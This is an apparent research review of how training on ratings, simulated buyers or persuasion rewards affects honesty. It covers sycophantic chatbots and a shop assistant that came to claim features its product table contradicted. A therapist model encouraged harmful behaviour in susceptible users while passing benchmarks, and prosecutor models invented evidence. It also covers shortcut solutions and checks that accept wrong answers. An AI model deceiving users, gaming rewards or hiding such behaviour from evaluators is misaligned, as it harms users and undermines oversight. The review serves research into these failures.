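Users' ratings would be a safer reward if people marked down chatbots that agreed with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't.

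People rated the agreeable replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that compared chatbots only, they also trusted the agreeable one more and were 13% more willing to use it again. But the agreeable replies made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

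Participants often described the agreeable models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Asking users to rate honesty instead of satisfaction may therefore not help much.

The experiments don't show that having a personal stake makes people worse judges. On a seven-point scale, the agreeable replies had a quality advantage of 0.46 points when people discussed their own conflicts, but 0.64 and 0.90 points when they only imagined a conflict. The set-ups also differed in other ways, and nobody rated the replies as an outsider. The conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about people who rate answers to their own prompts therefore remains open. The study had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the advantage may reflect a dislike of disapproval. All the participants were in the United States.

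Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a critical letter to *Science*, described by Simanaitis (2026), a reader named Meng argues that people are also likely to be sycophantic and that making models less so could make them seem less empathetic. Cheng and colleagues replied that people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, so no single human baseline is a perfect comparison. The dispute affects the 49% figure more than the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply with each other.

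### Training a sales assistant to satisfy buyers

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on users' preferences, which Cheng and colleagues didn't do. But the users were simulated, so no person supplied any of the training feedback. The model played a shop assistant that could see a table of each product's features. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the buyer, who could see at most the prices and had to ask about a required feature, such as 8K resolution on a television. The larger model decided what to buy and chose which of two conversations it preferred.

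When the simulated buyer rated the service before learning what it had bought, training steadily raised satisfaction while the value of the purchases fell. *Machine Bullshit*, a later paper from the same group, examines what the trained assistants told buyers. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. In one, the table showed that the cheapest product had the required feature; in another, it showed that the product lacked it; and in the third, it left this unknown. Another language model then classified what the assistant claimed. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

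| What the table showed about the feature | Assistant claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 21 when the fact was unknown and by about 16 when it was unfavourable. Llama 2 7B changed similarly. The claims therefore became much less informative. Each row covers a third of the scenarios, so the table supported 73% of the assistant's positive claims before training. After training it supported 39%, barely more than the 33% expected if the assistant always made a positive claim.

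To find out whether the assistant had misread the table or had stopped reporting what it said, the researchers compared its claims with its answers to a separate multiple-choice question about the same fact. They call the result the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between p, the probability that the model gives a statement in the multiple-choice question, and y, which is 1 if it tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it tells them it is false. It can be calculated as

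r = (average p when y = 1 − average p when y = 0) × √(q(1 − q)) / σ

where q is the share of statements the model affirms and σ is the standard deviation of p. Suppose a model affirms half of the statements and σ is 0.35. If p averages 0.8 for the statements it affirms and 0.2 for those it denies, r is 0.86 and the index is 0.14. If the averages are 0.55 and 0.45, r is 0.14 and the index is 0.86. A consistent liar would also have a low index, because its claims would depend on p in reverse, so the sign of r is needed to tell lying from honesty.

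Training raised the index by 0.285. The assistant made positive claims much more often, even when its multiple-choice answers gave those claims a low probability. The researchers conclude that it had mostly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about what was true.

"Belief" here means only the model's answer to a question in another format, with no buyer to please. The shop assistant had the unfavourable fact in its prompt and usually claimed the opposite. This fills a gap left by the question-answering experiment of Wen and colleagues, where the policy usually lacked the text it needed to answer correctly. But the shop assistant only had to look the fact up, so the result does not show whether the same would happen when a model has to work out the truth by a long argument.

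Some of the harm came from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The researchers estimated how much each type of misleading language reduced the value of a purchase, on a scale from −1 to 1. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, while the loss from unverified claims hardly changed. These estimates are less certain than the figures for plain claims about a product, because a language model identified the paltering, and people asked to label such language agreed with one another only slightly more than chance.

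DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues on philosophical grounds that RLHF makes this indifference unavoidable, because its reward is one in which "truth carries no gradient". That goes too far, because raters do favour truthful answers to some extent. The argument fits the simulated shop better, because the buyer rated the assistant before finding out what the features were.

### Singling out susceptible users

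A policy can also do well with most users while harming a few. Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings. In one, the model acted as a therapist to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. The researchers made some of these users susceptible, so they approved when the model encouraged the harmful behavior, while the others rewarded sound advice.

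Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to advise the others appropriately. It identified the susceptible users from background information about their character. The result also held when this information didn't describe them as gullible.

Optimization can do this because it changes the probabilities of answers separately for each prompt. If susceptible users' prompts are recognisably different, the model can earn more reward by treating those users differently. Overall ratings would hardly reveal the problem. Even if all of the 2% switched from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, approval would rise by only 2 percentage points, and a developer would probably read that as an improvement.

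Standard tests also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved those scores, so a developer relying on them might think the problem was solved. But it did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

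The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in one setting it led to a subtler problem. The model was supposed to book travel, but the booking tool returned an error. As in Lang and colleagues' software installation example, the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded when it was trained without the filter, but with the filter it learned to talk them out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

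Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either. When the researchers let a trained therapist model reason in writing before it answered, it almost always justified encouraging harmful behaviour as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The training hadn't included written reasoning, so the ratings had never directly rewarded these justifications.

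The experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how many real users would give them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of users who rate this way would be enough to produce the harmful behaviour. They didn't train on real users because doing so would have been costly and possibly unethical. The behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

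### Asking for feedback after the outcome

If users approve too early, a natural remedy is to ask them later. Liang and colleagues call feedback given before the outcome foresight and feedback given afterwards hindsight:

foresight value = average value of the outcomes the user expects
hindsight value = average value of the outcomes that follow from the user's decision

An answer can raise the foresight value simply by making the user more optimistic. Suppose a buyer needs an 8K television and the assistant wrongly says that a particular television is 8K. In the researchers' scoring, a suitable product at the lowest price scores 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the buyer is 90% sure that the television is suitable, the purchase has an expected score of 0.8, so the false answer scores higher than an honest one that leads to no purchase. Once the television arrives, the purchase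 scores −1, and the honest answer scores higher.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones could be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome. A simulated buyer makes a decision, learns whether the product meets the requirement, and only then gives feedback. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the assistant's claims about the product, so false claims can't improve it. Training on this feedback raised satisfaction and the value of the purchases.

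The team then tested the finished assistants on 200 people. The participants shopped for products to meet given requirements, chose questions from a short list and read answers the assistants had generated in advance.

| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
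| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at first, although one led them to much worse decisions. A test based on immediate ratings, like the one OpenAI ran before releasing its update, would have shown no meaningful difference between the assistants.

The remedy is easiest to apply where the outcome is quick and clear. Here the simulation could read the correct answer from the product table, so a developer could also have checked the assistant's claims directly with a verifiable reward. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing learned nothing more, so anyone the assistant had wrongly talked out of a good purchase had no reason to lower their rating. A policy trained on such feedback could learn to be too discouraging, much as the filtered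 booking assistant did.

For a longer argument, the simulation would have to predict what happens when someone relies on the conclusion, and the simulation might make the same mistake as the policy. If both calculated the driver's journey at 45 mph, the simulated trip would take 80 minutes and confirm the wrong answer. Liang and colleagues accept that complicated chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction avoids simulation, but it depends on users eventually discovering their mistakes. If a chatbot convinces a user that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault, the user may remain satisfied with the advice for years.

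## What happens to accuracy when persuasion is the reward?

Ratings reward persuasion only indirectly, because people may also like an answer for being clear, kind or correct. A developer can reward persuasion directly by scoring a model on how far it moves a listener's belief towards an assigned position. This is an extreme case of training on human judgement, because the score no longer depends on whether anyone thinks the answer is good.

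### Selecting the most persuasive reply

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, in which 76,977 UK adults talked to language models about politics. It covered 19 models and 707 political positions. The model argued for an assigned position in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group who had no such conversation.

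The team used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, they used best-of-N sampling to choose the highest-scoring of 12 replies, or 20 in the last experiment. This is light optimization, with a KL divergence of about 1.6 per reply for N = 12.

On two open Llama models, this selection added 2.32 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. On leading commercial models the gain in persuasion was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their replies vary less and so leave less to choose from.

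The team also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points but had no clear effect on persuasion, so training on persuasive examples didn't in itself harm accuracy. Accuracy may have risen because some of the examples came from models that were larger and more accurate than the Llama models.

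### More claims, and more false ones

Persuasive conversations tended to contain many checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of these claims a conversation's information density. They tried eight prompts, including ones that asked for storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt asked for facts and evidence, and it was 27% more persuasive than a prompt that just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the prompts, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The team estimates that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions. Giving the model information about the listener added only 0.43 points.

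A later experiment supports this account by changing the amount of information directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) limited how much the AI could write, and the AI's persuasiveness fell to human levels. The number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did better.

Models that made more claims tended to get a larger share of them wrong. When prompted for facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Under that prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under a different prompt. A language model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

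Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16%. Inaccurate claims would therefore rise from about one per conversation to nearly seven, and accurate claims from about five to 16.

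Trading accuracy for persuasiveness is worse for reasoning than for political opinion. A voter can drop one false claim and still have several good reasons left, but a proof fails if any necessary step is false. A listener who counts supporting claims would prefer a longer proof, even though it has more steps that could be wrong. If each step independently had a 16% chance of being wrong, a five-step proof would be sound 42% of the time and a 20-step proof 3% of the time.

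The number of claims explains only a small part of the gain, though. Selecting replies with the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model must also have selected for something else, such as more relevant claims or better presentation.

### Is falsehood a cause or a by-product?

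False claims could become more common because they persuade people, or because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of ones it knows to be true. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. When they told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but persuasion did not rise (the estimated change was −0.73 points, which could easily be chance). Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion after the team controlled for the total number of claims.

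The fabrication test is weak because the instruction added so few false claims. In a conversation with 20 claims, an extra 2.51% amounts to about half a false claim. The result across conditions is better evidence, but it isn't very reassuring. If persuasion depends only on the total number of claims, then a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, and a reward for persuasion doesn't favour true claims over false ones.

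False claims seem to matter more when the position itself is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for it or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of these theories as false. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9 points, so the truth had no clear advantage. When the model promoted a theory, 22.8% of its claims were plainly false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one.

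In another experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. Arguing against the theories remained about as effective as before, but arguing for them now raised belief by only 4.55 points. The average number of substantive claims per conversation fell only from 12.6 to 12.0, so a shortage of claims can't explain the difference. The instruction may have made the model argue less forcefully, but the simplest explanation is that it had relied on false claims.

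These results are compatible. On most political issues, each side has true facts to cite, so a persuader gains little by making up false ones. Far fewer true facts support a false conspiracy theory, and a wrong answer to a reasoning problem is more like that. No sound argument leads to 45 mph in the driver's example, so any argument for it must contain a false statement or a bad inference.

### Prosecutors who invent evidence

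Stronger optimization produces far more fabrication. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models as prosecutors in 1,221 cases heard between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so anything else the prosecutor presented as evidence was invented. This makes fabrication much easier to measure than in an open political discussion.

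The juror was also a language model. It read the prosecutor's arguments over three rounds and gave a probability of guilt after each one. The reward was

final belief in guilt − initial belief in guilt + 0.1 × format score

where the format score encouraged answers with the required layout. A neutral juror started at 50%. A stubborn juror started at 10%, with instructions to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments.

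After 100 training steps, the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters both moved the stubborn juror by an average of 86 percentage points, from 10% to about 96%, compared with 49 and 37 points before training. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Fabrication was less common against the neutral juror; the 4-billion-parameter model made up at least one claim in 73% of those cases, compared with nearly all cases against the stubborn juror. The models also carried fabrication over to tasks they weren't trained on, where they had to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to change their diet.

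In one case, two men stood accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video", although the trial took place no later than 1913. A human juror would presumably have noticed the anachronism, but this juror had been told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence and that whatever was revealed "is always true", so it had a reason to accept every invention. The prosecutor was instructed to be honest, but its reward didn't depend on honesty.

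The rise from one fabrication to six shows how a policy exploits a listener who can't check an argument's quotations and has been told to trust them. It isn't an estimate of how people would respond. A rater judging an argument about a document they haven't read is in a partly similar position, but hasn't been told that the quotations are genuine.

### Honest strategies also worked

Wei and colleagues then asked whether the reward favoured dishonesty in particular. They had another language model look for 42 persuasion strategies in 8,800 attempts at the test cases. They classified 31 strategies as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned strategies distort the facts, for instance by inventing or misrepresenting evidence, or coerce the juror, for instance by dictating what probability to assign or misstating the burden of proof.

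A simple correlation between a strategy and the juror's final belief would be misleading, because some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better arguments. The team subtracted the average effects of the case, the prompt and the model from both the juror's belief and the record of which strategies the prosecutor used, then measured the correlation between the two remainders.

Misrepresentation, coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations with the juror's belief in guilt. Several acceptable strategies, including appeals to logic, also had positive correlations, so an honest prosecutor could earn reward too. Training moved towards fabrication partly because the reward didn't depend on how the juror came to believe in guilt. The correlations don't prove that each strategy changed the juror's belief, because the team didn't assign most of the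 strategies at random and used a language model to identify them.

### Did the model recognise its own inventions?

A model that fabricates a claim may be deceiving deliberately, or it may have confused the claim with the real evidence. To distinguish these, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They showed each claim to the model with the case's evidence and asked whether it was true. In one version, they asked the question on its own. In the other, a judge interrupted the model while it was acting as prosecutor, partway through the argument containing the claim, and demanded a truthful answer.

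At any given stage of training, the model recognised fabrications from late in training more easily than early ones, which suggests that the fabrications had become more blatant. But it got worse at recognising the same set of fabrications as training progressed. It also made more mistakes as prosecutor than when it was asked the question on its own. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications were deliberate, in the sense that the model could identify them as false, while others were errors.

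The apparent loss of ability may instead reflect a greater inclination to answer "true", which would also have lowered scores because every claim in this test was false. Prosecutors trained to present everything as established fact might well acquire that inclination. Including genuine evidence in the test would have distinguished between the two explanations.

### What reduced the fabrication

Instructions and good examples helped only at first. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor definitions of all 42 strategies and banned the 11 misaligned ones. This reduced use of the banned strategies by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger one before reinforcement learning began. Training first on 614 honest arguments reduced it further. But the models soon returned to the banned strategies when the reward still depended only on the juror's belief. In some cases, a model listed the banned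 strategies in its written reasoning and then used them in its argument.

Training the model to recognise fabrications didn't solve the problem either. Its accuracy at recognising them rose to nearly 100%, but the prosecutors used almost as many misaligned strategies as before. Knowing that a claim is false makes little difference if the model has no incentive to leave it out.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that a language model found in the argument, and trained for 200 steps. All the runs in the table used the instructions about strategies, and some began with honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini.

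| Prosecutor and preparation | Change in misaligned strategies per case | Change in how far the juror's belief moved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, instructions only | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| 4 billion parameters, honest examples first | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, instructions only | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, honest examples first | −60.5% | +48.5% |

With the penalty, the prosecutors became more persuasive and used fewer misaligned strategies, but their persuasiveness increased much less than it did without the penalty. Under the standard prompt, training without a penalty increased the shift in the juror's belief by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one.

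The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, and distortion is the more serious problem for reasoning. This may be partly because the penalty subtracts 0.3 from the reward however many times the prosecutor uses false information, so a prosecutor that has invented one witness can invent five more with no further penalty. Fabrication also still increases the reward whenever it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3, which is plausible when the juror starts at 10%. Penalizing each invented claim separately would be an obvious thing to try.

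The same language model served as the juror, applied the penalty and measured the result, so some of the apparent improvement could be fabrication it failed to detect. Doctoral students checked its verdicts on 30 arguments, including some from penalised models, and agreed with 95% of them. That makes widespread undetected fabrication less likely, though the students could see the model's verdicts when they judged the arguments.

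### Competing for simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found smaller effects when the goal was to win customers, voters or readers. Two models with about 8 billion parameters wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, with instructions to be truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, who chose between pairs of messages. The researchers trained each model to imitate the messages most of the audience preferred, and in one version also to predict the audience's comments.

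The share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, a 188.6% increase, while its win rate rose by 7.5 points. One of these posts changed the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80. In the same task, the other model's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, but the pattern was weaker with a second simulated audience, whose members were described by age, education and income instead of by biography. On average, populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims still increased with this audience, disinformation in the election task didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

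El and Zou also tested one model's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so appeal learned from a simulated audience can carry over to a human one. But misrepresentation had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60% of that model's pitches, so the false claims can't account for much of the preference. They also note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might punish fabrication.

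### Persuasion without false statements

A persuader doesn't have to state anything false. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender influences a rational receiver only by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose 10 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. A prosecutor finds a type of evidence that is present in the cases of all ten guilty defendants and ten of the innocent ones, and reveals only whether each case has it. The judge should then assign a 50% chance of guilt to each of those 20 defendants, and so convicts them all. The prosecutor has said nothing false but has won twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants, so half the convictions are wrong.

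The judge's average belief hasn't changed, however. It is 50% for 20 defendants and zero for the other 80, which still averages 10%. This is a general rule of the theory: if the receiver starts with an accurate belief and knows how the sender chooses what to reveal, then

average belief after persuasion = belief before persuasion

A sender facing such a receiver can't earn a reward for raising average belief, like the one in the Old Bailey experiment. The sender can earn it only when the receiver starts with an inaccurate belief or doesn't allow for how the sender selects or invents evidence. The stubborn juror's 10% starting point came from an instruction, not from the real share of guilty defendants, so some of its change of mind may have been justified. But the unjustified part raised the reward just as much.

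Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to design a training method. A model with 3 billion parameters argued for positions on controversial topics, and its reward depended on another model's stance afterwards, measured on a seven-point scale. Training increased its average gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also became more persuasive to two models that it hadn't trained against, so it hadn't just learned the quirks of one listener. The most common strategies among the models in the study were citing evidence, establishing credibility and stressing the impact of a decision.

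This result may not be more encouraging than the Old Bailey results, because Cheng and You classified the types of argument and not the truth of the claims. An invented statistic would also count as evidence. Their theory assumes that the sender can't lie, but their trained model wrote free text and earned the same reward whether or not the text was true. Methods for training models to persuade are still improving. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a model that won full acceptance from simulated listeners 52.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the best model without such training.

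### Does this carry over to ordinary preference training?

In ordinary preference training, nobody tells the policy which conclusion to defend, and this is probably the most important difference. A prosecutor with a weak case can't get a higher reward by arguing for acquittal, so it has to make the case for guilt more convincing. A policy answering the driver's question can switch from 45 to the correct answer, 40, and training rewards the switch if raters find the correct argument even slightly more convincing. The corrected version of the experiment by Wen and colleagues fits this pattern. A policy that can't find the answer, as in the original version, is closer to the prosecutor's position.

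Some evidence from a commercial model suggests that accuracy can fall as persuasiveness rises even without a reward for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they treat as the same size but with different post-training by OpenAI. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. Both changes are larger than those from the reward model the researchers built to maximise persuasion. But they couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so human preferences may not be the cause. They also measured accuracy only when the models were being used to persuade someone, which isn't how people normally use them.

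In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants discussed conspiracy theories with a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Those who heard arguments for a theory rated them 4.11 out of 5 on average, while those who heard arguments against rated them 3.84. The first group also said they learned more and found the model more collaborative. A reward model trained on these ratings would score the misleading conversations higher. However, participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so they may have been rewarding agreement. Each of them also heard only one side, whereas a rater who compares two answers can see the objections to a false one.

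El and Zou's training is the closest of these to ordinary preference training, because the audience chose the better of two messages. It also produced much less falsehood than the Old Bailey experiment. But El and Zou trained the model to imitate the preferred messages in a single pass, while Wei and colleagues ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning against one trusting juror. The difference may therefore come as much from lighter training as from a better reward.

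## Can people reward the reasoning and not only the answer?

Checking only the final answer leaves no room for persuasion, but it ignores the derivation and doesn't work for written proofs. To reward good reasoning, somebody or something has to grade it.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

Models can be good at final answers but poor at writing arguments. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, tested models on problems like those of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Grok 4 correctly answered 73.1% of 400 short-answer problems but earned only 18.6% of the marks when experts graded its proofs on 30 advanced problems. DeepSeek R1 scored 60.8% on the short answers and 3.8% on the proofs, while Google's contest system, Gemini Deep Think, scored 80.0% and 65.7%. The two sets contain different problems, so the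 gap in scores doesn't show how many of the right answers rested on bad arguments.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They call it solution hacking when a model reaches a correct answer by replacing the step the problem was meant to test with a shortcut. A model might recall a plausible formula and fit the constants, extend a pattern from a few cases, or guess an answer and check it against only one of the conditions. A panel of three language models searched for shortcuts in solutions by leading models. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems, and 37.4% of those to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. On the harder problems, the flagged share of each model's correct answers ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older and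 weaker model.

On easy mathematics the rate was only 0.5%, which fits the earlier finding by Wang, Wang and colleagues that invalid reasoning rarely reaches the right answer on MATH-500. Difficulty isn't the only factor, since the rate was 16% on a hard physics benchmark but 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, perhaps because an integer is easier to guess and check than a formula.

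These rates are rough. Experts with doctorates labelled 300 of the solutions, and the panel agreed with them 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But the experts had found shortcuts in 35% of this sample. With the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever shortcuts made up less than about 30% of solutions, so some of the lower figures could be too high. (The panel must raise fewer false alarms on easy problems, since it flagged almost nothing there.)

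The category also includes some valid reasoning. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. The argument is still complete, since only one set of six consecutive primes can have that product.

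The team also told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, the share flagged for shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. The models mostly declined to answer instead of finding a proper derivation.

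All this evidence comes from finished models, so it can't establish that final-answer rewards taught them the shortcuts. Successive versions of GPT and Gemini used fewer shortcuts. Claude Opus followed the same trend until version 4.8, which used more than its predecessor.

### When the check accepts wrong answers

A verifiable reward can also be wrong about the answer itself, for example when a program passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If p is the share of outputs that the check accepts, and q is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, then

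share of outputs that are correct = p × (1 − q)

The reward depends only on p. Suppose the check accepts 60% of outputs and 30% of those are wrong, so 42% of all outputs are correct. If training raises acceptance to 80% but also raises the wrong share to 50%, only 40% are correct, although the reward has gone up by a third. In general, correctness is falling whenever

p × (rate at which q rises) > (1 − q) × (rate at which p rises)

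The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. Moya and colleagues identify two influences on q. First, training reinforces accepted errors because they earn reward, and it does so more strongly as they become more common. Second, a change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may boost accepted errors even more, or it may limit them.

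A developer can't detect the problem from the training record alone. The check gives the same verdicts whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong, so the record is the same and no analysis of it can tell the two cases apart. The developer needs outside information, such as an audit that establishes whether particular answers are correct.

In the team's demonstration, a small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that began wrongly but had the right last two digits, so copying it earned full reward. After reinforcement learning, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited answers that had passed and adjusted training to make the wrong ones less likely. Auditing all of them produced 97.2% correct answers,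 and auditing a quarter produced 95.2%.

The collapse isn't typical, because the researchers planted the hint and had first trained the model on some answers that exploited it. The result on partial audits is more useful, since it suggests that a developer may not have to examine everything. But these audits were always right, and an audit of an argument may not be, because it depends on someone's judgement of the argument's steps.

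### Labelling each step

Process supervision scores individual reasoning steps, while outcome supervision scores only the final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems with whole-number answers.

Annotators saw each problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. In the driver's example, the wrong solution has four steps: both legs cover the same distance, the two speeds therefore deserve equal weight, the mean of 30 and 60 is 45, and 45 lies between the two speeds. Only the first would count as correct. The annotators' marks on 1,560 solutions gave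 9,856 step labels, which the team used to train a reward model. The team trained another reward model only on whether each solution had reached the right answer.

For each test problem, the language model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. The last column gives the share of solutions with right answers that had at least one wrong step.

| Training, and how the team chose the solution | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
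|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers; majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions; majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation; reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation; reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement from the final-answer reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement from the step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

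Supervising the process barely changed how often the final answer was right. It mattered more for the reasoning. When the model had trained only on final answers, a fifth of its right answers contained a faulty step. Even a reward model trained only on final-answer labels removed most of these faults, and its predictions matched the human step labels better than the labels it was trained on. One likely reason is that a faulty step seldom leads to the right answer when that answer is a whole number, so the two kinds of label mostly agree. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to the dataset they used.

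The differences among the last four rows are too small to rank the methods, partly because the human raters disagreed. For imitation with the step reward model, the rate of faulty reasoning was 0.5% if both raters had to find a mistake and 6.5% if one was enough. The raters were checking answers to school problems and had a reference solution.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI applied process supervision to MATH, a harder set of competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps, and OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains that, unlike in outcome supervision, the reward model is trained to predict a person's verdict on each step, so it no longer learns to approve a flawed solution that reached the right answer by luck. The same paper puts the improvement over outcome supervision at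 about 8%. The system solved 78% of a representative sample of the problems by using this reward model to choose among many solutions.

### Why developers went back to final answers

Step labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for ways to generate them automatically. In one common method that *PRO-Step* (2026) reviews, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step is scored by how often the final answer is right. This needs no annotators, but it makes process supervision depend on outcomes again. The false claim that both speeds deserve equal weight would get a good score if the model often recovered from it and reached the right answer.

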